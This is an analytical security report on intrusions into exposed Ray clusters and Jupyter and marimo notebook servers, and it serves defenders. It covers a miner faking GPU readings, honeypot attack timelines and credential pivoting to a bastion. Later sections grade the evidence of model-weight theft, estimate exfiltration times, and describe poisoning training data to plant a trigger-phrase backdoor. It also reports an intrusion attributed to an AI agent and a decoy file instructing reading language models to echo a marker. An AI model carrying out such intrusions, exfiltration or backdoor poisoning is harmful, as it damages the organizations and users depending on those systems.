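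Hiding things this way is an established technique. *Declawing PUMAKIT*, by the Elastic researchers Sprooten and Groenewoud, describes an earlier module that intercepted 18 kinds of requests from programs to the kernel. Their *Unmasking The Unseen* (2025) distinguishes kernel modules from tricks that work outside the kernel, among ordinary programs.

SANSAR used both. Its second disguise was a modified version of NVML, the Nvidia library that monitoring tools use to read a GPU's condition. When a tool checked how busy the GPU was, the altered library returned 0%. It also replaced the temperature with a random value between 36 and 46°C and the power consumption with one between 100 and 200 watts. An administrator who ran Nvidia's standard monitoring command would have seen a cool, idle GPU while a miner was using it.

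The invented numbers weren't entirely realistic. An idle data-center GPU usually draws less than 100 watts, so 180 watts at 0% activity should look odd, and a real chip's temperature doesn't jump around randomly. But people mostly look at the activity figure, and an automatic alert for busy GPUs would never have gone off.

SANSAR would also be harder to shut down than the botnet that depended on GitLab. It received commands through Tor, which hides a server's location. A separate back door looked up its server's address in a smart contract, a small program on the Ethereum blockchain that no hosting company can take down. The Hacker News doesn't say how many victims there were, so SANSAR may be a rare case or the first known example of a common kind of attack.

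Oligo had reported a 0% reading a year earlier, but with weaker evidence of a hidden miner. In ShadowRay 2.0, Lumelsky and Elbaz saw a machine with 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory in use while Ray's dashboard showed no GPU activity, and they concluded that a miner was hiding there. A language model that is loaded but idle looks the same. Ray's dashboard also normally gets its figures from Nvidia's library, which reports on the whole chip, so a miner should show up even if it runs outside Ray. If Oligo is right, something must have altered the readings. Oligo doesn't identify what did, whereas Elastic found the altered library in SANSAR's case.

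A GPU reading passes through several layers of software. The driver, which is part of the kernel, gets it from the chip and passes it to a library, which passes it to a monitoring tool or Ray's dashboard. An intruder with administrator access can change any of these layers. Checking the reading with a second tool on the same machine doesn't help much, because that tool probably uses the same library and certainly uses the same kernel. A central dashboard has the same weakness if it only collects the numbers each machine reports about itself.

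A normal reading from a machine that may be compromised is therefore poor evidence that nothing is wrong. An alarming reading still deserves attention, since an intruder has little reason to fake signs of a miner. The same applies to process lists and log files. Electricity meters and cloud bills are harder to falsify from inside the machine, and a miner also slows down the owner's training jobs.

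## What have attackers done with open notebook servers?

Attackers have used open notebook servers to mine cryptocurrency, flood other servers with traffic and steal credentials. In 2026 they also used stolen credentials to get from a notebook into databases and other machines. The best-documented cases took place on decoys that security companies set up, so they are much better evidence of what intruders try to do than of how many organizations lost anything.

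### Qubitstrike

In the Qubitstrike campaign, which Bill described in October 2023, an intruder opened a terminal on Cado's decoy Jupyter server and installed a miner. The decoy was a real machine, not a program imitating one. Cado had left fake AWS keys on it that would alert the company if anyone used them.

The intruder connected from an address in Tunisia and took 195 seconds to enter six commands, which suggests that a person was typing. The first few checked the processor, tested for administrator access and listed the files in the current folder. The last one downloaded a script that did the rest automatically:

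- It stopped rival miners and emptied the system's log files.
- It started the miner XMRig under a name that made it look like part of Python.
- It installed Diamorphine, a rootkit that hid the miner from lists of running programs.
- It scheduled itself to run again every day and added the intruder's SSH key, so the intruder could return even if the owner closed the notebook server.
- It searched the disk for files with any of 28 names that often hold passwords or keys, and sent their contents to the intruder through the messaging service Telegram.
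- It tried to copy itself over SSH to other machines that the administrator's account had connected to before.

Soon after Cado was alerted that someone had opened the file of fake AWS keys, it received a second alert that someone had tried to use them. The intruder asked AWS which role the keys belonged to and then stopped, probably after recognizing them as bait. The attempt shows that the intruder wanted access to a cloud account as well as a machine to mine on. The intruder showed no particular interest in GPUs, checking only the CPU, and XMRig mainly mines on CPUs.

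Bill found one hint that the intruder had real victims. The intruder's online repository contained a second program, which received commands through the chat service Discord. The program's code included its Discord password, so Cado could watch the channel where infected machines reported. The channel was named "victims" and contained 17 addresses. Some may have belonged to the intruder's test machines or other companies' decoys. It is also unclear whether the intruder reached them through Jupyter, because the Discord program never ran on Cado's decoy.

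The Discord program had much the same security hole as an open notebook server. It did not check who had sent a command meant for all the infected machines, so anyone with access to the channel could have run programs on every one of them.

### Panamorfi and a miner for two operating systems

Aqua Security's *Panamorfi* describes an intruder who used a decoy Jupyter server to attack other people's servers. The intruder downloaded an archive containing two Java programs. According to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing “Panamorfi” Distributed Denial-of-Service (DDoS) Campaign Targeting Misconfigured Jupyter Notebooks* (2024), one program connected to the intruder's Discord channel to receive orders. The other sent a target so many connection requests that the target could stop responding to real users. This second program came from a package for attacking Minecraft game servers.

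Flooding a server takes network bandwidth rather than GPUs, so a cheap rented machine can be as useful as an expensive one. Most of the harm falls on the target, and the notebook's owner may learn of the break-in only from a complaint or a large bill for outgoing traffic.

The Singapore agency's alert of August 6, 2024 called the campaign "ongoing", but it referred to "reports" of the attacks and probably relied on Aqua's work, so it is weak evidence that anyone in Singapore had been attacked. Aqua had seen the flooding tool only on misconfigured notebook servers, and the server it describes was Aqua's own.

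In 2025 Cado Security recorded another cryptomining attack on a decoy, described in *Exposed Jupyter Notebooks Targeted to Deliver Cryptominer*. The intruder's first commands tried to install a Windows program and, if that failed, fetched a script for Linux. Someone exploring the machine by hand would have known which system it ran, so the attack was probably automated.

Both versions installed a miner. On Windows, a program posing as Java downloaded an encrypted copy of the miner from one of three code-hosting sites, so removing the files from one site would not have stopped it. On Linux, the script installed the same miner in two ways, and Cado could not explain why. Cado writes that the script scheduled one copy to run every ten minutes, but the schedule Cado published runs once an hour, at ten past. The difference hardly matters, because the script also had a loop that kept restarting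 the miner.

Cado lists nine currencies that the miner could produce. The wallet address Cado published has the format of a Monero address, so the attackers may have mined only Monero.

The attackers' server also held a version of the attack for websites written in PHP. Cado noticed similar methods in earlier attacks on Ivanti's remote-access devices and on Korean web servers. The attackers were probably looking for any machine that would run their miner, whether or not its owner did AI research.

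### The missing check in marimo

Marimo is a newer open-source notebook tool that, like Jupyter, has a terminal and can require a token. In April 2026 its maintainers disclosed a flaw, CVE-2026-39987, that let strangers use the terminal without a token.

Marimo communicates with the browser partly through WebSockets, connections that stay open so both sides can send messages at any time. Each kind of WebSocket connection needed its own login check, and marimo's developers had added one to every kind except the terminal's. The maintainers wrote in their advisory that the terminal connection "lacks authentication validation" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026). Anyone who opened that connection got a command line with the permissions of the marimo program.

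The software security company Endor Labs says the flaw bypassed the token even when an operator had set one, and that the command line in marimo's default container images commonly had administrator rights. Unlike an exposed Jupyter server with its token on, an exposed marimo server with this flaw was open to strangers unless the operator had put a separate login in front of it.

Anyscale warned in 2023 against depending on login code, and marimo's flaw is a good example of the risk. Marimo's maintainers fixed it in version 0.23.0. The flaw doesn't show that having no login is safer, since a marimo server without one would have been open from the start, and updating it would not have helped.

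### The first attack on marimo

The maintainers published their advisory at 21:50 UTC on April 8. Within hours, the cloud security company Sysdig set up decoys running the vulnerable software. Sysdig's *Marimo OSS Python Notebook RCE* (2026) dates the first attack on the decoys to 07:31 the next morning, 9 hours and 41 minutes after the advisory. Attackers may have reached real servers sooner, because Sysdig could not record an attack until its decoys were running and an attacker had found them.

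The first intruder ran a short script to confirm that commands worked and disconnected after nine seconds. Two minutes later, the intruder returned and explored the machine by hand. On a third visit, at 07:43, the intruder opened a settings file containing fake AWS keys, then looked for SSH keys. About 13 minutes passed between the first connection and the theft of the keys. Sysdig describes a complete theft of credentials in under three minutes, but that counts only the third visit.

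The intruder returned more than an hour later, read the same file again and checked the command history, perhaps to see whether rivals had been there. Sysdig saw no attempt to install a miner or a back door. In the first 12 hours, another 125 IP addresses scanned or probed the decoys without exploiting the flaw.

Sysdig reports that no public demonstration of the attack existed at the time and that the intruder built the attack from the advisory's description. But Endor Labs reports that the advisory itself contained a full demonstration. Sysdig may have looked only for separate attack code, or the maintainers may have expanded the advisory later.

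The attack consisted of opening one connection, which is easy to prepare in ten hours without AI. Sysdig takes its speed as a sign that criminals use AI to turn advisories into working attacks. Some surely do, but Sysdig also judged that this intruder explored the decoy by hand.

### From the notebook to other systems

Sysdig kept its decoys running, and Clark (2026), in *CVE-2026-39987 update*, counts 662 "exploit events" from April 11 to 14. The post attributes them to 11 addresses in one place and 12 in another, and its list has 12 entries, one of which covers a range of five addresses. The number of events is a poor measure of the number of attackers, since a single address in Germany produced 195 of them.

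After getting in, intruders most often searched the environment variables for credentials, such as cloud keys, database passwords and keys to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Two intruders also used credentials they had found:

- The intruder from Germany made more than 15 failed attempts to open a reverse shell, then took a database password from an environment variable and logged in to a decoy database. Over the next five minutes, this intruder ran nine queries to find out what the database held.
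- An intruder using addresses in Hong Kong took the password to Redis, a program that stores data in memory, and repeatedly copied everything in it. The data included what looked like an administrator's login session.

Another intruder in Hong Kong tried to install a new version of NKAbuse, a back door that receives commands through a blockchain-based network. The files were on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, under a name resembling VS Code, a code editor. Clark notes that tools for finding malicious models would have missed the files because the page contained no model. The name suggests that the attacker expected software developers to be using these machines.

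One of the addresses belonged to AARNet, the network that connects Australian universities. Its user spent two hours on a decoy server and confirmed that commands worked by making the decoy look up a domain name, as the ShadowRay intruders had done on Ray clusters. The user could have been a criminal on a compromised university machine, or a student or researcher testing the flaw.

On May 10 an intruder got much further. Clark (2026), in *AI agent at the wheel*, describes four steps:

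1. The intruder entered through marimo's terminal and found two cloud credentials on the machine.
2. One of them gave access to AWS Secrets Manager, a service for storing passwords and keys, where the intruder found a private SSH key.
3. The key opened an SSH bastion, which is a guarded gateway that people must pass through to reach an internal network.
4. On the bastion, the intruder found a database password and used it to copy an internal database.

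Clark says the whole attack took less than an hour, but the post's timeline runs from 18:23:44 to 19:32:23, which is almost 69 minutes. The work on the bastion took less than two minutes.

Clark concludes that an AI agent carried out the later steps, choosing each command after reading the result of the last. One piece of evidence is a Chinese comment meaning "See what else we can do" among commands that arrived about every ten seconds from six addresses. The commands also printed dividing lines between their results, which are useful to a program reading the output but not to a person at a terminal.

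Another of Clark's arguments is weaker. The intruder copied a table named "credential". Clark treats the name as a guess typical of a language model, because nothing on the bastion identified the application that used the database. But the intruder had requested a list of its tables eight seconds earlier and could have read the name there. An AI agent is still the most likely explanation for the evidence as a whole.

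### When did the eight seconds start?

In September 2026 Sysdig reported that a person working without AI had gone from a marimo notebook to an SSH bastion in eight seconds. That time covers only the last run of a program the intruder had spent hours preparing.

According to Sysdig's timestamps in The Hacker News' *Human Attacker Exploits Marimo RCE, Reaches SSH Bastion in Eight Seconds* (2026), the intruder first connected to the notebook at 12:52. The intruder opened a new connection at 18:57:22 the same day, retrieved an AWS key at 18:57:26 and logged in to the bastion at 18:57:30. Mascellino (2026), in *Human Attacker Hits Machine-Speed Exploitation of Marimo RCE*, reports that the intruder had spent about four hours writing and correcting the attack code and had stored eight scripts on the machine. After reconnecting, the intruder needed only one command to start the sequence.

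The comparison with the May attack depends on when the clock starts.

| | May 10, attributed to an AI agent | Reported in September, attributed to a person |
|---|---|---|
| First connection to the notebook | 18:23:44 | 12:52 |
| Start of the final sequence | 19:26:31 (first request to AWS) | 18:57:22 (new connection) |
| Login to the bastion | 19:30:30 | 18:57:30 |
| Time from the start of the final sequence | About 4 minutes | 8 seconds |
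| Time from the first connection | About 67 minutes | About 6 hours |

The AI agent was more than five times as fast when measured from the first connection. The person's final run was quicker because a finished program doesn't have to stop and decide what to do next. Those eight seconds therefore measure the program's speed, although Sysdig presents the case as proof that skilled people can move at machine speed. A defender would still have had almost no time to react once the last run began, but there was more to notice over the whole session, in which the intruder entered more than 850 commands in about nine hours.

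The environment was almost certainly a decoy, although neither Mascellino nor The Hacker News calls it one. Sysdig had put a file in the notebook's container with instructions for any language model reading it to repeat a hidden marker. A security company is unlikely to leave such a trap on a customer's working server. If Sysdig also supplied the AWS key and the bastion, it had decided in advance that an attacker could get from one to the other. On a real network, the notebook's credentials might not have given access to anything so valuable.

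The same trap suggests the May attack also hit a decoy. Sysdig says every AI agent it has profiled attacking this flaw repeated the marker, which would mean the file was there in May too.

The September intruder opened the trap file twice without repeating the marker, which is Sysdig's main evidence that the intruder was human. An AI agent that ignores instructions in the files it reads would have done the same, so the trap alone doesn't prove that a human was involved. The hours of debugging make Sysdig's conclusion more convincing.

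### One machine or a whole cluster

An intruder on a notebook server normally controls one machine, with perhaps eight GPUs for mining cryptocurrency. An intruder on Ray can use the scheduler to reach every node, and a large cluster may have hundreds of GPUs.

An intruder needs credentials to get beyond the notebook server, which helps explain why several of these intruders searched for them within minutes. In the May attack, every step after the first machine depended on a key or password from the step before. Qubitstrike tried to spread over SSH, which could work only where the compromised account could log in to other machines without a password. Some research clusters allow such logins between their nodes so that programs can start work on several machines at once. On those clusters, a single open notebook could give an intruder access to many of the machines.

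The credentials can also be worth more to an attacker than the machine. A small notebook server with a key to a company's whole cloud account may be more useful than a large Ray cluster whose cloud role can read only one storage bucket.

### What decoys can show

A decoy has no legitimate users, so its owner can treat every login as suspicious. The owner can also record commands where the intruder can't delete them. On a real server, Qubitstrike's script would have emptied many of the logs an investigator needs. Decoys therefore provide good evidence of which tools intruders use, what they look for first and how quickly they move.

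Researchers can learn very little from decoys about how many real servers attackers have entered. Oligo could examine real victims in the ShadowRay campaign because open Ray dashboards show past jobs to any visitor. Jupyter has no similar public list of commands typed in its terminal, which may be one reason so much of the evidence about notebooks comes from decoys. Hou and colleagues tested whether Jupyter servers responded without a credential but did not check whether intruders had entered them.

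CISA added the marimo flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities and gave federal agencies until May 7, 2026, to deal with it. But CISA doesn't publish the evidence behind its entries, so the listing doesn't show that anyone had broken into a real organization's notebook.

A decoy's contents also affect what intruders do there. Sysdig's decoys held database passwords, so intruders tried the databases. The intruder from Germany did this only after the reverse shells had failed. Clark doesn't explain the failures, but owners of decoys often block outgoing connections to keep intruders from attacking others. On a real server, the first reverse shell might have worked, and the intruder might never have opened the database.

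Decoys probably attract careless attackers more than careful ones. Someone who wants a particular laboratory's data has no reason to enter an unknown server, and a skilled intruder may recognize a decoy and leave, as the Qubitstrike intruder seems to have done after one request to AWS. A decoy also has no owner whose training job slows down or whose cloud bill rises, so it can't show how long a break-in would go unnoticed or how much it would cost. A decoy without a trained model can't show whether an intruder would have copied one.

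## Did attackers reach or take model weights?

Some of the Ray clusters that attackers entered belonged to real companies and held trained models, so they are better evidence about theft than decoys are. Attackers could almost certainly read the weights on some of these clusters, but nobody has publicly confirmed that an intruder copied weights out through an open Ray dashboard or notebook server.

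No one has publicly identified a frontier laboratory (a company that trains the most advanced models) as a victim of these attacks. Oligo Security named no victims of either ShadowRay campaign. Its 2024 report mentions OpenAI only as a user of Ray and as the issuer of some access tokens that other organizations had left on compromised machines.

### Four grades of evidence

People who write about these campaigns use "access", "exposure" and "theft" for quite different things. There are four separate claims to make about weights, and each needs more evidence than the one above it:

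1. *Present.* Weights were on a compromised machine or on a drive connected to it.
2. *Readable.* The attacker's account had permission to open them.
3. *Examined.* The attacker listed them, searched for them or opened them.
4. *Copied out.* A copy left the owner's network.

The table gives each of Oligo's findings the highest grade that the published evidence supports. Many of the findings are passwords or keys, and their grades apply to the credentials themselves, not to any weights they might give access to.

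| Grade | 2024 report | 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Present | None | A network drive with a 240 GB archive of code, models and datasets |
| Readable | Models in production workloads; credentials for databases, cloud accounts and Kubernetes; private SSH keys; tokens for Hugging Face, OpenAI, Stripe and Slack | Model files on disk; source code and user data; security tokens and cloud roles |
| Examined | None | AWS credentials, which the attackers searched for |
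| Copied out | Password hashes | Credentials for a MySQL database |

Each item in the bottom row is a few lines of text. The password hashes from the first campaign appeared in job output that the intruders could read from outside, so they only had to print the hashes to get them out. Lumelsky and Elbaz write that attackers in the second campaign took MySQL credentials from environment variables and configuration files, and that these credentials gave full control of a database behind a working product. They don't publish a record of the transfer or say that anyone used the credentials.

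The evidence shows that intruders could have read model weights, but not that they read or copied them. Intruders with root access could open nearly any file on a machine's own disks. Even without root access, their jobs normally had the same permissions as the owner's training jobs, which have to read the weights.

Oligo's researchers found many of the tokens by searching the code, command lines and environment variables of running programs. Intruders could have found the tokens on their list, but the list doesn't show whether any intruder noticed them.

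### Model files and the keys to them

In 2025 Lumelsky and Elbaz found proprietary models on some of the compromised machines. They included a file of weights saved by PyTorch, a common tool for training models, and a "frozen graph", which stores a model's structure together with its weights. An attacker who copied a frozen graph could probably run the model without the company's source code, though some machines held that too.

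Lumelsky and Elbaz wrote that attackers "could steal" these models. Wiz, a cloud security company, made the claim stronger by listing "proprietary AI models and datasets" among what the intruders exfiltrated, meaning copied out. Its summary otherwise follows Oligo's report closely and adds no evidence. Oligo's 2025 report also makes a stronger claim about the first campaign than its 2024 report did, stating that attackers had used the servers to "exfiltrate data from live AI workloads". The only direct evidence of theft in the 2024 report concerns password hashes.

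The credentials may have mattered more than the disks, because companies often keep large models in cloud storage. Oligo Security found access to accounts at AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft's Azure and Lambda Labs, which rents out GPUs, but doesn't say what those accounts could reach. If one of them could read a storage bucket containing weights, a thief could have downloaded the weights to another computer without going through the Ray cluster. The only trace would have been in the cloud provider's access logs, if the owner had turned on logging for that bucket.

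The private SSH keys could open other machines built from the same template, since these often accept the same key. The Hugging Face tokens gave access to companies' private repositories, and some allowed the holder to add or overwrite models. Write access normally includes download access, so an intruder could probably have used these tokens to download unpublished weights.

Database credentials are the least relevant to model weights, since companies seldom store large models in a database. These credentials put customers' records at risk instead. On some machines, an intruder could also have changed the data or encrypted it for ransom.

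### The 240 GB archive

In the second campaign, a compromised server was connected to a network drive that Lumelsky and Elbaz describe as containing everything the company had been doing "for the past few years". A caption in their report says the 240 GB is compressed and would expand to "petabytes".

That is very unlikely. A petabyte is a million gigabytes, so the archive would have to expand more than 4,000 times to reach one petabyte and more than 8,000 times to reach two. Gzip, a standard compression program on Linux, can't compress even a file of zeros much more than 1,000 to 1. Source code usually compresses to between a third and a tenth of its size. Weights compress much less because their digits have few patterns a compression program can use, and collections of images or video are usually compressed already. If the archive expanded two to five times, it would hold between about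 half a terabyte and 1.2 terabytes, so the caption's writer may have meant terabytes.

The mistake affects only the size, and 240 GB is still enough space for about 17 models with 7 billion parameters each (parameters are the numbers that make up the weights), or for one model with 70 billion parameters and 100 GB left over.

The archive is in the "present" row because Oligo doesn't say whether the intruders could open it. File servers often don't give an administrator of a connected machine special rights over shared files. The intruders could probably read it anyway, since the company's own jobs presumably used the drive.

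Oligo also doesn't say who made the archive. A company backup is the most likely explanation. It would be much more worrying if the intruders had made it, because attackers commonly pack files into one archive before copying them out.

### How long would a copy take?

A model's size in bytes is its number of parameters times the bytes used to store each one. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 140 GB, which is 1,120 gigabits at eight bits per byte. At 1 gigabit per second, copying it takes 1,120 seconds, or about 19 minutes.

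| What the thief copies | At 100 megabits per second | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model with 70 billion parameters (140 GB) | 3 hours 7 minutes | 19 minutes | 2 minutes |
| The archive on the network drive (240 GB) | 5 hours 20 minutes | 32 minutes | 3 minutes |
| A model with a trillion parameters (2,000 GB) | 44 hours | 4 hours 27 minutes | 27 minutes |

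These times assume a connection that runs at full speed throughout, and real transfers are slower. A checkpoint from the middle of training is often around seven times as large as the finished model, because it includes extra values that the training program keeps for each parameter. A thief who wants only to run the model doesn't need to copy those values.

Lumelsky and Elbaz saw one reverse shell that had been open for 22 hours, long enough to copy the 140 GB model about 70 times at 1 gigabit per second. Copying it once in that time would require only 14 megabits per second, which is slower than many home connections.

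Other reverse shells lasted for weeks. In their 2026 report on TeamPCP, Lumelsky and Elbaz describe two that started on September 21 and 26, 2025, and were still active on November 2, after 42 and 37 days. In 42 days, a thief could copy 140 GB at only 0.3 megabits per second, which would be very hard to notice in a busy cluster's traffic. The start dates come from a list of running programs, so the connections may have dropped and resumed.

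Firewalls probably wouldn't have stopped the transfer. The infected machines were already downloading scripts from GitLab and connecting to mining pools, so they could open at least some outside connections. The cost wouldn't have stood out either, since copying the model would add about $13 to the owner's bill at 9 cents per gigabyte, a typical AWS price for outgoing data.

Oligo doesn't say whether any machine with a long-lived reverse shell held weights, so the arithmetic isn't evidence that any were stolen. But a model's size clearly wouldn't have prevented its theft.

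### Why miners may leave weights alone

A cryptocurrency miner starts earning money as soon as it runs. The mining pool pays the attacker automatically, and Lumelsky and Elbaz saw regular payouts in the second campaign. The same miner works on almost any machine, so an attacker can install it on hundreds of clusters without finding out what they hold.

Stolen weights take more work to sell. The thief has to find the right files, figure out what the model does and look for a buyer with the hardware and skill to run it. The thief and buyer also have little reason to trust each other. The buyer will want to test the model before paying, but once they have a copy, they no longer need to pay. After a sale, the thief can sell the same files to the buyer's competitors.

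Many stolen models would be worth little. Anyone can download open-weight models for free, and a company's custom model may be useful only to that company and a few rivals, who would risk a lawsuit if they bought it.

A frontier model would be worth much more, but a thief would still find it difficult to make money by selling the public access to it. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that even a state such as Russia could not match OpenAI's prices, because it lacks the GPUs and the economies of scale. Banerjee makes an exception for a model that the public can't already use and that beats the competition on price and performance. Banerjee describes the post as hastily written, but the argument is sound for a thief who wants to run a public service.

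A company can get some of a frontier model's abilities without its weights through distillation, which means asking the model a very large number of questions and training another model on the answers. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), US agencies accused six China-based companies of doing this to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The accusation suggests that demand for these abilities is strong, but also that buyers have an alternative to stolen weights.

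Access tokens for paid AI services are easier to sell than weights. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes "LLMjacking", in which criminals use or resell a company's access to language models and leave the company with the bill. Google's investigators found fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and a total of $1 million at some organizations. The OpenAI tokens that Oligo found in 2024 could be used the same way.

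### Why that gives little comfort

A thief who has trouble finding a buyer for stolen weights can instead demand money from their owner. The threat is to publish several years of the company's work, and the thief doesn't need to understand the models to make it. TeamPCP has already made money from extortion.

An intruder can also sell their access. Greig reports that some groups behind LLMjacking specialize in gaining access and then hand it over to others, who resell it. The same arrangement would work for a Ray cluster. A cryptominer who doesn't know what the cluster's models are worth could sell an open reverse shell to someone who does.

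A state-backed thief stealing a model for a government's own use doesn't need a buyer. The thief could submit one job, copy the model files and leave. Mining cryptocurrency would only draw attention, because it keeps processors busy and slows the owner's jobs.

Oligo would have been less likely to find such a thief. Most of the clusters its researchers identified and reported in 2024 already had miners or reverse shells on them, so its sample consists largely of intruders who left obvious traces. The sample is poor evidence about anyone who tries to stay hidden, though it is good evidence about criminals who mine.

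RAND, a US research institute, studied what it would take to defend frontier model weights against attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states. The study lists 38 ways to attack and estimates which of them each kind of attacker could manage, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. All of these attackers could easily submit a job to an open Ray dashboard.

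### Tampering with a model

An intruder can do harm by altering a model without copying it, so the four grades don't measure this danger. The owner may go on using, selling or publishing the altered model.

On a training cluster, an intruder could change the training data or the training program. A few thousand added examples, for instance, might teach a model to approve any request that contains a certain phrase but behave normally in the company's tests. Oligo Security warned in 2024 that attackers could infect models during training or make them less accurate. The owner can check a finished model for changes by comparing it with a trusted copy, but the next checkpoint in a training run has no such copy because the weights are still changing.

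An intruder with one of the Hugging Face tokens could have harmed other organizations by replacing a company's model, since everyone who downloaded it afterward would get the intruder's version. The intruder might not need to alter the weights. PyTorch has traditionally saved models as pickle files, which can contain code that runs when a program opens them, so the intruder could use a replaced model to take over any computer that loads it. Hugging Face keeps earlier versions of a model, which would help the owner undo the change but wouldn't help people who had already opened the file.

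Neither of Oligo's reports on the ShadowRay campaigns describes an intruder altering a model. But TeamPCP's later attacks on Trivy and LiteLLM relied on similar tampering, and the group would need few new skills to alter a model.

### The Fireworks AI breaches

The case closest to a confirmed loss of weights is an October 2026 break-in at Fireworks AI, which runs and trains models for more than 10,000 customers. On November 9, the company said the break-in had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited number of accounts (Claims Journal, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*, 2026). According to 杨's Chinese-language news report *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (2026), the incomplete models were a few customers' unfinished weights.

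Fireworks doesn't say in the accounts of its notice that copies of the weights left its systems. The case therefore fits the "examined" grade, although it is reasonable to suspect theft.

It also doesn't appear to have started with an open research interface. In early October, somebody used internal Fireworks credentials to get into customers' accounts. Later that month, intruders broke into a cloud provider that hosted the company's research and development machines. On October 24, they used that access to reach the machines and run what Fireworks called "an unauthorized workload". Intruders do similar things on open Ray clusters, but none of the reports mentions Ray or Jupyter, or explains how the intruders got into the cloud provider.

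The accounts also differ on which break-in reached the models. Claims Journal connects the models with the first break-in, while 杨 gives one list of affected data for both and says the second exposed more.

According to 杨, the attackers wanted access tokens to resell, as in other LLMjacking cases. If so, criminals who came for something else still reached unfinished weights, which is relevant to the miners on Ray clusters.

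### Why the lack of reports is weak evidence

The owner of stolen weights may never find out, because copying leaves the original files unchanged. A large upload can look like a routine backup, and a small laboratory may not record where its outgoing traffic goes. Oligo's researchers could read Ray's job lists, but they don't report having any victim's complete network records, which would be the best place to look for signs that weights were copied out.

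Victims who do investigate may need weeks to get an answer. When Fireworks published its first notice on October 9, it had found no sign that model data was exposed. It reported the opposite a month later, after hiring outside investigators and suffering a second break-in.

Other companies may discover a theft and not disclose it. Data breach laws mostly cover personal information, so a company that lost only weights might not have to tell the public. In early 2023, an intruder got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work and took details about the design of the company's technology. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* reports that OpenAI told only its staff and board, and that *The New York Times* made the breach public the following year. The intruder is not thought to have taken training data or algorithms, and nothing connects the case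 to Ray or Jupyter.

The lack of public reports counts against the possibility that extortionists and data sellers regularly take weights from open clusters. Extortionists usually publish samples of what they took, and sellers advertise stolen data, so some of those weights would probably have turned up on an extortion site or for sale by now. A thief who wanted the model for private use would have no reason to advertise it.

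## Which defences stop these attacks, and which do not?

Most of the intruders in these campaigns connected to a program that required no credential, so a working login or a closed port would have kept them out. Neither defence stops every attack. The browser attack reached Ray on a loopback address behind a firewall, and the marimo flaw let strangers open a terminal without the token. Once an intruder runs code, other controls can limit the damage or help the owner notice it, but they can do little to hide a model from a training job, because the job has to read the weights.

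### One secret for the whole Ray cluster

Ray uses one secret token for an entire cluster. The operator sets it before the cluster starts, and every node and every program that submits work needs a copy. Saglam explains that Ray checks the token on requests from users and on traffic between its own components, though it exempts some traffic between programs on the same node.

Ray looks for the token in an environment variable or a file. If an operator names a particular file and that file is missing or empty, Ray stops with an error instead of starting without a login, according to Ray's *Token Authentication*. Clients then present the token in different ways:

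- *Command-line tools and nodes* send it in the "Authorization" header of each request.
- *Browsers* show a box when someone opens the dashboard. The user pastes in the token, Ray checks it, and the browser keeps it in a cookie for up to 30 days.
- *Programs behind a proxy* can use a separate header that only Ray reads, because some proxies remove the standard one.

Ray rejects any request with a missing or incorrect token before running anything.

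The cookie doesn't make DNS rebinding work again. Browsers match cookies to a site's name, not its IP address, so they don't send a cookie for "localhost" with a request to the attacker's site, even after the attacker has pointed that site's name at the victim's own machine.

### What the token leaves unprotected

The token travels as readable text over an unencrypted HTTP connection, so anyone on the network path can copy it. Ray's guide for Kubernetes warns about this, and Ray's developers recommend adding an SSH tunnel, a VPN or an encrypting proxy. A criminal scanning the internet is rarely on that path, but another user of a shared research network might be.

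Tokens also never expire. To change one, the operator has to stop the cluster, restart it with a new token and give that token to everyone who needs it. If a student leaves a lab in the middle of a three-week training run, the lab has to interrupt the run or let the student keep access. The cookie expires after 30 days, but the student can paste the same token in again.

Everyone with the token has the same permissions, so the operator can't let a colleague read the charts without also letting her submit jobs. The operator also can't tell from the token who submitted which job.

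A researcher's clusters may also share a token, because Ray's launcher, a tool that rents machines and starts a cluster on them, copies the token from her laptop to every cluster she starts. Unless she arranges otherwise, an intruder who reads the token on one cluster can use it on any other cluster they can reach. An owner who finds an intruder should therefore replace the token as well as close the port. KubeRay, a tool for running Ray on Kubernetes, avoids the problem by generating a separate token for each cluster.

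Ray's developers could also leave a gap by mistake. Most connections between Ray's components get the token check automatically, but developers have to add it by hand to each new service that uses HTTP. Marimo's developers made this kind of mistake when they left the check off the terminal, though there is no sign that it has happened in Ray.

### A rollout in three steps

| Version | Release | Token by default |
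|---|---|---|
| 2.52.0 | November 26, 2025 | Off |
| 2.59 | Probably between late August and mid-November 2026 | On for local clusters |
| 2.61 | Probably not before mid-November 2026 | On for every cluster |

The later dates are inferences. On August 19, 2026, Saglam still called the token "opt-in" and said Anyscale was working toward making it the default. The newest version was then probably 2.56.1 or slightly later, based on the July release notes in *github ray-project/ray ray-2.56.1*. By mid-November, Ray's documentation described 2.59's behavior as current and explained what to prepare before upgrading to 2.61.

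Saglam's original announcement may have misled some users by describing token authentication as "an opt-out", which normally means that a feature is on unless someone turns it off. In version 2.52.0, users had to turn token authentication on.

Leitschuh, who had demonstrated the browser attack, reported this default as a flaw. The security company Miggo lists it as CVE-2025-34351. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* lists only version 2.52.0 as affected, even though the token was still off by default nine months later. A scanner that relied on this version information would not flag version 2.56.1, which very probably has the same default.

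Clusters with several machines came last because Ray can't set up their tokens by itself. On a laptop, all of Ray's processes normally run under one account and read the same file, so Ray can create a token the first time it starts, and the user may never notice. If each machine in a larger cluster created its own token, the tokens wouldn't match and the machines would reject one another's connections. A person or a tool has to copy the same token to every machine. If an operator upgrades without doing this, the cluster could fail to start.

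In the intermediate versions of Ray, a head node started by hand turns authentication on if it finds a token, but a worker node ignores its copy unless the operator also changes a setting on the worker. The worker then can't join the cluster, even if it runs on the same machine as the head node. A researcher who once created a token for her laptop could run into this problem months later, and the quickest fix is to turn authentication off.

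From Ray 2.61, a head node won't start without a token. Nodes and clients whose settings don't match the cluster's get an error, and Ray never falls back to running without a login.

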